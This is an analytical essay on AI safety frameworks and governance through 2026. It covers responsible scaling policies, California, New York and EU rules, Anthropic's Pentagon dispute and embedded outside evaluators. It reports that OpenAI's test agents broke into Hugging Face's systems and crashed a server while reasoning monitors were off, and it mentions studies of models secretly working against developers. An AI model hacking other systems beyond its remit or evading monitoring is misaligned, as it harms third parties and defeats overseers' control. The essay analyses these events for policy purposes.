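Ken Dawber, a reader of Mozilla's post about DigiNotar, objected that a single organisation was acting as "judge, jury and executioner" and wanted outsiders to decide such cases. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla replied that DigiNotar had no right to a place on the list, and that users who disagreed could choose another browser. That answer was fair for Firefox but weaker for Apple, because Apple's 398-day limit applied to all applications on its devices, according to Google's *Certificate Lifetimes*. Changing browsers on an iPhone would not have avoided the limit. Website owners, who have to replace the certificates, also had no vote.

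A browser maker also judges the conduct of issuers that vote against it. Entrust, which had opposed the limit in both 2019 and 2020, lost Chrome's trust in 2024 and sold its public certificate business the next year. Google cited repeated failures to follow the rules, and there is no good evidence that the votes influenced its decision, but Entrust had no independent body to appeal to.

Most of these decisions also suited the browser makers' own interests. DigiNotar's intruder obtained false certificates for Google's sites and Mozilla's add-ons site, and Symantec's first known mistake involved google.com. Shorter certificate lifetimes mean more work for issuers and website owners but less for browser makers, which don't have to track cancelled certificates for as long. Sleevi listed this among the benefits in 2019. Google has also run its own issuer since 2017. The rules still protect users,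 but they are little evidence of whether these companies would impose a safety rule that seriously harmed their own interests. EFF asked W3C's members, including browser makers, to limit their own legal rights, without success.

European law now provides one public check on browser makers. A maker that acts against a qualified certificate over a security problem must tell the authorities, who investigate and can ask it to reverse the decision. This gives issuers something close to the outside judge that Dawber wanted. It also gives a role to governments, and the researchers feared that a government might want to protect an issuer that was spying for it.

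## AI companies' safety frameworks: from an outside proposal to law

Browser makers can drop a certificate issuer from their list of trusted issuers, but nobody has that kind of power over an AI company, so in 2023 people who wanted limits on the most capable models began by asking the companies to set their own. ARC Evals (later renamed METR), a small non-profit that tested models for dangerous abilities, proposed that a company decide in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous for its current safeguards, test for them as it built more powerful models, and stop if they appeared before better safeguards were ready. A published policy of this kind is now usually called a *safety framework*. As of 2026, California requires large developers to have one, and so does the European Union's code of practice for the companies that sign it.

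### The parts of a framework

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes five parts of such a policy, which are limits on what the company is prepared to handle, protections, tests, a response when a model exceeds the limits, and ways for others to check that the company keeps its word. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage.

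For these models, Anthropic promises to use classifiers, separate programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers for dangerous content. It also pays people who find ways around its safeguards, and it protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

Testing whether a model has crossed the threshold is harder. Anthropic (2026) explained in February that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't show that a novice could make a weapon with a model's help. The company supported a laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Anthropic has applied the safeguards to the relevant models since May 2025, without being sure in every case that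 a model had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government in autumn 2023, describes a commitment to pause training or delay release if a model outgrew its safeguards, until the company could follow its own safety procedures. Employees can now report breaches anonymously, and about once a year an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

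Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop better classifiers. This is the company's own account, and the company might have built them anyway. But the policy made strong safeguards a condition of releasing certain models, so managers who wanted to release those models had a reason to fund the safeguards.

ARC Evals had no competing product, but it was much closer to the companies than a campaign group would be. METR credits Paul Christiano with much of the proposal's intellectual content. He had worked at OpenAI, and in September 2023 he was a trustee of the body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. Holden Karnofsky, who helped with the wording, later joined Anthropic and led the 2026 rewrite of its policy. Some of the proposal's influence therefore came from people the companies already knew and trusted.

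### Copying a rival or answering a minister

Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023, a week before ARC Evals put its proposal online. But Anthropic said that the Alignment Research Center, which ARC Evals was then part of, had initially suggested such policies.

OpenAI published a similar framework on 18 December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic presents this as an example of the race to the top and says rivals adopted its standard "within a few months", although Google DeepMind took eight months.

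The British government has a competing claim. Its agenda for the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, published on 4 September, already included how to put "risk-mitigation measures at frontier AI organisations" into operation. That month the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked the leading companies to set out their safety policies. According to the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), the request covered nine areas, starting with "responsible capability scaling". Anthropic answered in a letter dated 5 October, and on 27 October the government published links to replies from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023), the government told the House of Commons, "We secured the publication of the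 main AI companies' safety policies," and it too spoke of a race to the top.

Several of the companies' replies fell short of a framework. In its guidance, the government had asked companies to say at what level of dangerous capability they would slow down or pause, but these replies described general safety practices and gave no such level. A critique written at the time, *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, judged that none of the replies came close to adequate. It also faulted the government for not asking about independent risk assessments.

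The dates do not show why OpenAI acted. It announced on 26 October that it was working on a "risk-informed development policy", five weeks after Anthropic's publication and one day before the government's. Both explanations predict an announcement at about that time. OpenAI may also have begun work before either publication, since ARC Evals had tested one of its models that spring. Drafts and internal messages from the summer of 2023 could show what its managers were responding to.

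For Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, the dates are better evidence of what led them to publish. All three could already read Anthropic's policy when they replied to Donelan in 2023, but they didn't publish full frameworks for more than a year. In May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before a third summit in France in February 2025. According to the AI Security Institute's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks*, the frameworks would define thresholds beyond which the risk to society would be intolerable. In the extreme case, the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in February 2025, after 16 months of not following Anthropic's example, and met the deadline set with governments almost to the week. The deadline is therefore the better explanation, although it left the companies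 to write the contents.

Companies also faced no penalty for missing the deadline. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund counted 12 companies with frameworks in early 2026, including Anthropic, so at least four of the 16 still had none.

Copying and government pressure were also more connected than the two claims suggest. A footnote in METR's proposal lists Donelan, Anthropic and a California state senator among those already discussing responsible scaling. So when the British government asked every company about capability scaling, it was passing on an idea from outside government that one company was about to adopt. The government could set Microsoft a deadline, which ARC Evals could not, but its question would probably have been vaguer without ARC Evals.

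### California's first attempt

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. An advocacy group linked to the Center for AI Safety was among the bill's sponsors. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe and, from 2026, hire outside auditors every year. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that did not comply.

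OpenAI, Google, Meta and several large technology investors opposed the bill, while Anthropic asked for amendments. It argued that nobody yet knew the best safety practices, so the state should let companies work out how to prevent disasters and punish those that caused one. Wiener accepted many of the changes. He dropped a planned state agency and the criminal penalties for false statements, and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it.

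Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost regardless of how they were used, and that it could give the public false confidence while smaller models did as much damage. The bill's opponents had made similar arguments. He was partly right, since training cost is a crude measure of danger, but the industry would have opposed a law that covered more models even more strongly.

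Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended making companies disclose more about their safety practices. Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, largely on that advice. An earlier version required outside audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill. In August, OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies satisfy California by signing the European code or making a safety agreement with the federal government. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

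Under SB 1047, a court could have considered whether a company's precautions were reasonable. SB 53 instead requires a large developer to publish a framework and follow it. If a company promises to test its best model for weapons-related abilities every six months and then misses a test, California can fine it. Missing that test would not be a violation if the company had promised to test only once a year.

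SB 53 is stricter in one respect than the first company policy (Anthropic, 2023), because it requires companies to plan for smaller disasters. Anthropic's policy gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. The California law's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

### New York, Illinois and the European code

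New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Its sponsors, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, wanted to ban the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, complained that the fines could threaten smaller companies, although the bill covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. The changes removed the ban on release and cut the maximum fine to $3 million.

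Illinois's SB 315 is similar to the California and New York laws. OpenAI groups the three together as measures that emphasise public reporting on catastrophic risks and safety incidents, whistleblower protection, and developer accountability. Anthropic also supports all three.

The EU started from a binding law, the AI Act, which required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, explains how they can do so. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote it after consulting about a thousand companies, campaigners, academics and others. Early drafts listed large-scale discrimination among the dangers that every company had to assess. The final version names four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful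 manipulation. The code calls for outside evaluators, but excuses a company that has looked for qualified ones and found none, or whose model is similar to one already known to be safe.

Meta refused to sign, saying that the code went beyond the law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Unlike a country that stays out of a treaty, Meta is still subject to the AI Act and has to show that it complies in some other way.

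| | Main duties | Highest penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks; report serious incidents | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days, or sooner if lives are in danger | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
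| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same, with 72 hours to report an incident | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |

For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum European fine is $600 million, as much as California could fine it for 600 separate violations. The European Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. This makes access to European customers conditional on compliance, and for a company that wants those customers, access is worth much more than the fine. The Commission gained these powers only on 2 August 2026, so there has been little time to see whether it is willing to use them against a large American company.

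### The pledge to pause

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic left this statement out when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect.

Anthropic gave several reasons. The thresholds had proved ambiguous, as with the biology tests, so reaching one did little to persuade other companies or governments to act. American politics had come to favour competitiveness over regulation. Some of the later safeguards were also beyond what one company could achieve. RAND, a research organisation, had said that the highest level of security, which is meant to stop the most capable governments from stealing a model, was "currently not possible".

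Its main argument, though, was that if one developer pauses while the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund add that the old rule gave Anthropic a reason to decide that it hadn't crossed a threshold, because crossing one would have required it to pause.

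The argument about competition predated 2026. METR's proposal suggested that a company might continue if rivals made stopping pointless, as long as it first pressed hard for regulation and then told its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's first policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 the company widened this to cover any rival that was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could therefore have kept the pledge and used the exception when it applied. Williams and Freund prefer an honest withdrawal to a promise that Anthropic was unlikely to keep. They think relying on the exception would have tempted the company to argue that its own models added little to the danger.

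In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, however, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. Williams and Freund themselves worry that other companies will weaken their policies and cite Anthropic as the reason. OpenAI had already written into its framework in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

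The critics' strongest evidence comes from Anthropic itself. In the July 2026 version, the company writes that the situation it fears, in which a careful company pauses and careless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic gave up the pledge before having to keep or break it, as OpenAI did with its promise to step aside for a safer project.

Anthropic still makes two firm commitments to delay, both for models that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams. It will delay if it has a clear lead, or if every competitor with such a model can show that it has the risks under control. Neither commitment applies if Anthropic is level with two rivals, one careful and one reckless, because it has no lead and one competitor is not safe. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but a binding promise to pause would put it at the greatest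 disadvantage in this one.

There is a similar gap between the safeguards Anthropic recommends for all developers and those it plans for itself. A second biological threshold covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons with effects comparable to Covid-19 or worse. Anthropic recommends that developers of such models meet a security standard that would probably require resisting theft by some governments. For its own models, it promises to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones, apply them to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers.

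Smaller changes had come earlier. METR's proposal gave two examples of dangerous abilities in an AI system: helping with bioweapons, and copying itself and surviving without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped treating the second as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, because it no longer thought the level of ability it had chosen was dangerous enough to require them. In May 2025, eight days before releasing the first model that needed its stronger security standard, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers the standard had to stop. It explained that the main danger came from users getting round the safeguards, not from employees stealing the model. That may be correct, but Anthropic can't expect outsiders to take its explanation on trust when it changed the standard just before having to meet it.

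Some of the changes made the policy stricter. Anthropic now has to publish a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally. Since April 2026, the trust that appoints some of its directors has been able to demand an outside review of these reports. Williams and Freund consider the reports a real gain but point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its own progress.

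### What the laws hold in place

SB 53 did not prevent the rewrite. The law allows a company to weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and explains any important change within 30 days. Anthropic also uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duties, so it can revise its voluntary policy without changing the legal document. The law makes it hard for a large developer to have no framework or to ignore the one it has, but the developer still decides how much to promise.

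The European code comes closer to METR's original idea. A company that signs it agrees to continue developing or selling a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Anthropic signed the code, so it has agreed to a softer version of the rule it removed from its own policy, softer because each company writes its own test of what is acceptable. The Commission can challenge a company's judgment, but its officials would have to understand a new model well enough to argue with the people who built it. The American nuclear regulator had the same difficulty with emergency cooling, even though it had its own laboratories.

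The state laws are shallow, in Downs and his co-authors' sense, for companies that already had frameworks, because they require little that those companies weren't already doing. They may require more of a developer that never published a framework, and they make it harder for the others to abandon theirs. This is still more than the Seoul promises achieved.

### OpenAI's call for mandatory rules

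On 9 September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules. Its own agents had broken into another company's systems that summer. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs proposed common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and incident reporting, all limited to the few laboratories with the most capable models. Lehane wanted Congress to act before it adjourned. He also endorsed four California bills, including one to designate qualified independent assessors and another to regulate AI auditors, and acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to support some of them.

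Many people suspect that companies support rules they already meet, and the record up to 2025 fits that suspicion well. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which would have let a court judge its precautions. It later supported SB 53, which requires a safety framework of the kind OpenAI had published in some form since 2023. Complying with such a law takes OpenAI little extra work and may take a less prepared rival more. In June 2026 OpenAI said that a comprehensive federal framework should override state laws on the same risks. If Congress passed a weak version, companies could end up with fewer duties than they have now.

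The suspicion explains the September proposals less well. Lehane wants companies to notify anyone whose systems or confidential information their models reach by breaking through security. OpenAI had just had such an incident, so the duty it was asking for would have applied to it. Independent assessment would also take some control away from the company, depending on who chose the assessors and what they could do with a bad result. Anthropic, too, wants the law to require independent evaluation, and says transparency alone is not enough. California's legislature voted for annual outside audits in 2024, in the bill that OpenAI opposed and Newsom vetoed.

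## Who moved AI developers and governments in 2026

The break-in by OpenAI's own agents may explain the company's call for mandatory rules better than any campaign or rival. In other cases in 2026, companies changed course in response to a competitor or to officials whose permission they needed. Early in the year, though, a government was trying to make an AI company less cautious.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

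The Pentagon began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers. That September it began insisting on being allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic said in a later court petition, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, that it gave up every restriction except two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. According to a court opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the Pentagon's terms on 24 February 2026, and Anthropic refused two days later.

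President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries, and told military contractors to cut commercial ties with it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

The Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million. By August Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, as Kahn (2026) noted in *Fortune*, so the entire contract came to about 0.3 per cent of a year's sales. Anthropic could afford to lose that, but the order to contractors put much more at risk because it could drive away customers who wanted Claude for non-military purposes.

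A supplier's power over a customer depends on how good the customer's next best option is. Suppose the Pentagon values Claude at 100 without restrictions and at 95 with Anthropic's two restrictions. It should accept the restrictions if a rival's unrestricted model is worth 90 to it, and switch if that model is worth 97. Claude seems to have been hard to replace at first. A month after the ban, the military was still using it in the bombing campaign in Iran, according to a Washington Post report quoted in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. Just before the ban, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply its technology.

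But that calculation leaves out the precedent. The Pentagon objected to any private supplier deciding how it could use a tool it had bought, and giving way once would have encouraged other suppliers to ask for limits too. It could also turn to OpenAI, which has its own Pentagon contract. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that criticised OpenAI's corporate restructuring, wants to know whether the company's safety committee reviewed that contract.

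The government had used two procurement laws against Anthropic, and the company challenged each in a different court. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the first designation temporarily in March and permanently on 27 August. She found that officials had wanted to punish Anthropic for publicly criticising them. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* describes the contradictions she pointed to. Hegseth had treated the company as so essential that he might compel it to supply the military, but days later he treated it as a possible saboteur. The government was also still discussing work with Anthropic on the company's new Mythos model.

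On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The law behind it covers "any person", while the law behind the first concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a military system (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed by its contract (quoted in ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). It also decided that the designation was a response to the refused contract term, not to the company's public advocacy.

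This ruling counts against the theory that building a technology gives a company influence over its safety. Anthropic can impose a limit on a customer because it trains the model and can make it refuse. The judges treated that ability as a lawful reason to exclude the company. Anthropic argues that under this reading, the law could apply to every government contractor. If the ruling stands, rivals considering the same two restrictions as Anthropic have a good reason not to adopt them.

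Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. A week later, a group of Catholic theologians and former security officials, including former CIA head Leon Panetta, supported the request, according to Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

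Anthropic stood by what it had said, though this did it some harm, and Claude operated under the company's restrictions while the Pentagon had no substitute ready. Anthropic's refusal did not change the Pentagon's rule. Hegseth had ordered in January that the department's AI contracts include "any lawful use" language, and Lin accepted that Hegseth was free to choose suppliers who would agree to it. After the two sides fell out, Anthropic relied mainly on a judge with no stake in the technology to protect the rest of its business.

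### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Not For Private Gain's timeline lists earlier warnings that did not make OpenAI end the tests. On 27 June, staff investigating suspicious activity traced it to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed the tests. After the attack, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had made the attack public and reported it to law enforcement.

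OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and tightened its security. In an update on 18 August, it attributed the slowdown to the attack and to a preliminary finding that Astra, its next model, might have reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's own safety framework. The framework therefore contributed to the decision, but it had also been in force in June and early July, when OpenAI carried on. Since then, the agents had harmed another company, and that company had made it public. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, and by early December thezvi's *AI #197* was calling GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model.

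The changes to monitoring may outlast the pause. OpenAI had acknowledged that the systems it uses to check a model's written reasoning were not running during the evaluations behind the attack. In September Lehane wrote that the company now monitored everything Astra did, including its written reasoning, and that a model had to pass an alignment test before wider use inside the company. He also listed stronger isolation for research systems and clearer rules on when staff should raise concerns. These measures address the faults that the attack exposed, so the accident is their most likely cause. It is harder to know whether they work as described, because the description comes from OpenAI.

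Lehane similarly attributed OpenAI's new support for some state bills to the "recent jump in capabilities". If that is right, the campaigners who had spent years asking for outside audits did not persuade the company, but they had made sure there were bills for it to support.

OpenAI also let outsiders examine the incident. *Fortune* reported on 26 August that two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, had published reviews alongside the company's own. This was fairly open compared with Philadelphia Electric, which at first refused to show the industry's inspectors its interviews about Peach Bottom. But OpenAI later fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's review. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, says the company accused them of sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. He takes no position on whether the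 dismissals were justified, but expects them to make other employees more careful about what they tell reviewers. Outside reviewers need staff to explain what the documents mean, so this caution could seriously weaken their reviews even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals.

### What two attorneys general obtained

OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to allow the October 2025 restructuring that turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general used that power to obtain 20 concessions. The most important one requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not the interests of shareholders, when deciding safety and security questions. A committee of the nonprofit's board can also demand precautions and stop a release.

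Here, officials who build nothing set the conditions, and there is some evidence that this has affected releases. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had held up other models. He said the company had not resisted. He was under oath but describing his own committee, and the public does not know which models he meant or how long they were delayed.

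No one outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the warnings of June and early July. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that the committee has staff to help oversee the company. Every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sits on the company's board. The agreements gave OpenAI a year to appoint a second director who serves only the nonprofit, and after ten months it had not.

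The agreements also require OpenAI to adopt its 2018 charter as the principles for carrying out its mission. The charter includes a promise to step aside for a safer project. OpenAI had stopped mentioning that promise, and two state officials may have preserved it. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that it still accepts the promise and to explain how it would keep it.

### Amodei's call for a slower pace

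Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, asking AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* presents the essay as a response to that year's hacking incidents. If that is right, an accident was the first cause here too. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejected it.

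OpenAI had said much the same three days earlier, on 9 September, when Lehane wrote that the industry needed shared standards for when development should slow or stop. Amodei may have made it easier for others to say so in public, but he did not have to persuade OpenAI.

Anthropic's conduct was slower to change. METR had been examining the company's internal data since mid-August, with what it called unprecedented access, and published two reports on 5 November. It estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's combined benchmark score, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to help from AI itself. Nearly all of this happened before Amodei's essay, so it shows how fast the company was moving when he gave his advice, not that he ignored it.

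In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that the public version of the risk report understated the acceleration.

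Amodei announced the first clear slowdown in his second essay, on 30 November. Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. It had also moved more than 100 technical employees from developing more powerful models to safety projects and related work. Amodei wrote that no particular incident had prompted the decision (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

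METR's published findings did not prompt the delay. Anthropic had mentioned it in its share prospectus on 26 October, ten days before the reports came out. The evaluators may still have influenced managers in private, since they had been interviewing employees for weeks.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the sceptical case about Anthropic's delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see training begin, and Anthropic itself decides when its security is good enough. Meanwhile, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The newsletter accepts that Anthropic probably delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk makes the prospectus better evidence of a delay than the essay, although the prospectus was written for investors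 and described the delay as a risk.

The delay is also small compared with the acceleration. At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic makes as much progress in a year as it would have made in about 99 weeks at the old rate. If it made no progress for six weeks of the year, it would still make about 87 weeks' worth. But the commitment is more demanding than the company's first pledge to slow down, in June, which applied only if every rival did the same. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research aimed at more powerful ones. Safety research is exempt, and the company decides what counts as safety research.

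OpenAI has published figures on how well its base models predict text over time and suggested that the figures could help the industry pace itself. They give outsiders a little more information about how fast models are improving, but publishing them does not commit OpenAI to slowing down.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In his first essay, Amodei also committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, and Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would too. No campaign described so far got a response that quickly, so this is the strongest case in 2026 for the view that a participant's example influences its rivals. By December both companies had signed agreements with evaluators.

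Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff could use its internal tools almost as freely as its own risk team. Anthropic gave them company computers and desks and cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Limits |
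|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | The company's risks, with nearly the access of its own risk team | Six people |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; it must confirm what employees say, or get OpenAI to, before publishing it |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
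| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

thezvi welcomes the OpenAI agreements but denies that they keep Altman's pledge. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages, OpenAI limits whom they may talk to, and none of the four has the job of checking whether it follows its own safety commitments. The three dismissed researchers agree with him. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access and asking colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised it. OpenAI replies that it has to balance access against security and confidentiality, and that the industry has no settled rules for such assessments yet.

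OpenAI presents the agreements as a way of meeting its commitments under the White House accord of 29 September, and credits neither Amodei nor Altman's pledge. It might well have admitted some evaluators anyway, since it had let METR review the July attack and Lehane had endorsed independent assessment before Amodei's essay appeared. Amodei's offer added access like an employee's, which OpenAI has not provided. His example seems to have changed what Altman promised within a day, but to have had much less effect on what OpenAI then did. Even so, Altman's promise gave people like Balesni something to hold their managers to.

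Anthropic's evaluators have not yet had a full test either. The November reports came from an earlier arrangement, according to the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Under that arrangement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the evaluators were free to share their main conclusions about risk, but that the company redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what was driving the speedup would help other developers go faster.

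He has a point, since a detailed account of how to accelerate AI research could add to the danger METR was measuring. But a company that only wanted to protect its commercial secrets would give the same explanation, and he mentioned those secrets too. METR could at least tell readers which conclusions depended on missing evidence. Its funding also partly answers Karpf's question about who would pay the evaluators. METR is funded by donations and takes no fees from the companies, though they give it free use of their models.

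### The White House accord

Trump did not accept the case for a slower pace. His circle was already attacking Amodei's views on regulation before the September essay. In August David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences.

On 29 September, however, Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and that no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding". OpenAI and Anthropic had asked for outside assessment earlier that month, so company heads probably had more influence on the contents than anyone else. Nvidia signed even though Huang had just rejected the call to slow down, which suggests that the accord has little to do with speed.

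The government gave up nothing in the accord, and Trump could sign it without changing his position. Its main visible result so far is OpenAI's evaluator agreements, if OpenAI's explanation of them is right. The company has some reason to prefer that explanation, because a six-week pilot satisfies the loosely worded accord but falls short of Altman's pledge.

Neither company treats the accord as enough. Lehane had written that voluntary standards should add to federal law, not replace it. In his November essay, Amodei asked Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. That is at least four times as long as the wait Anthropic has imposed on itself.
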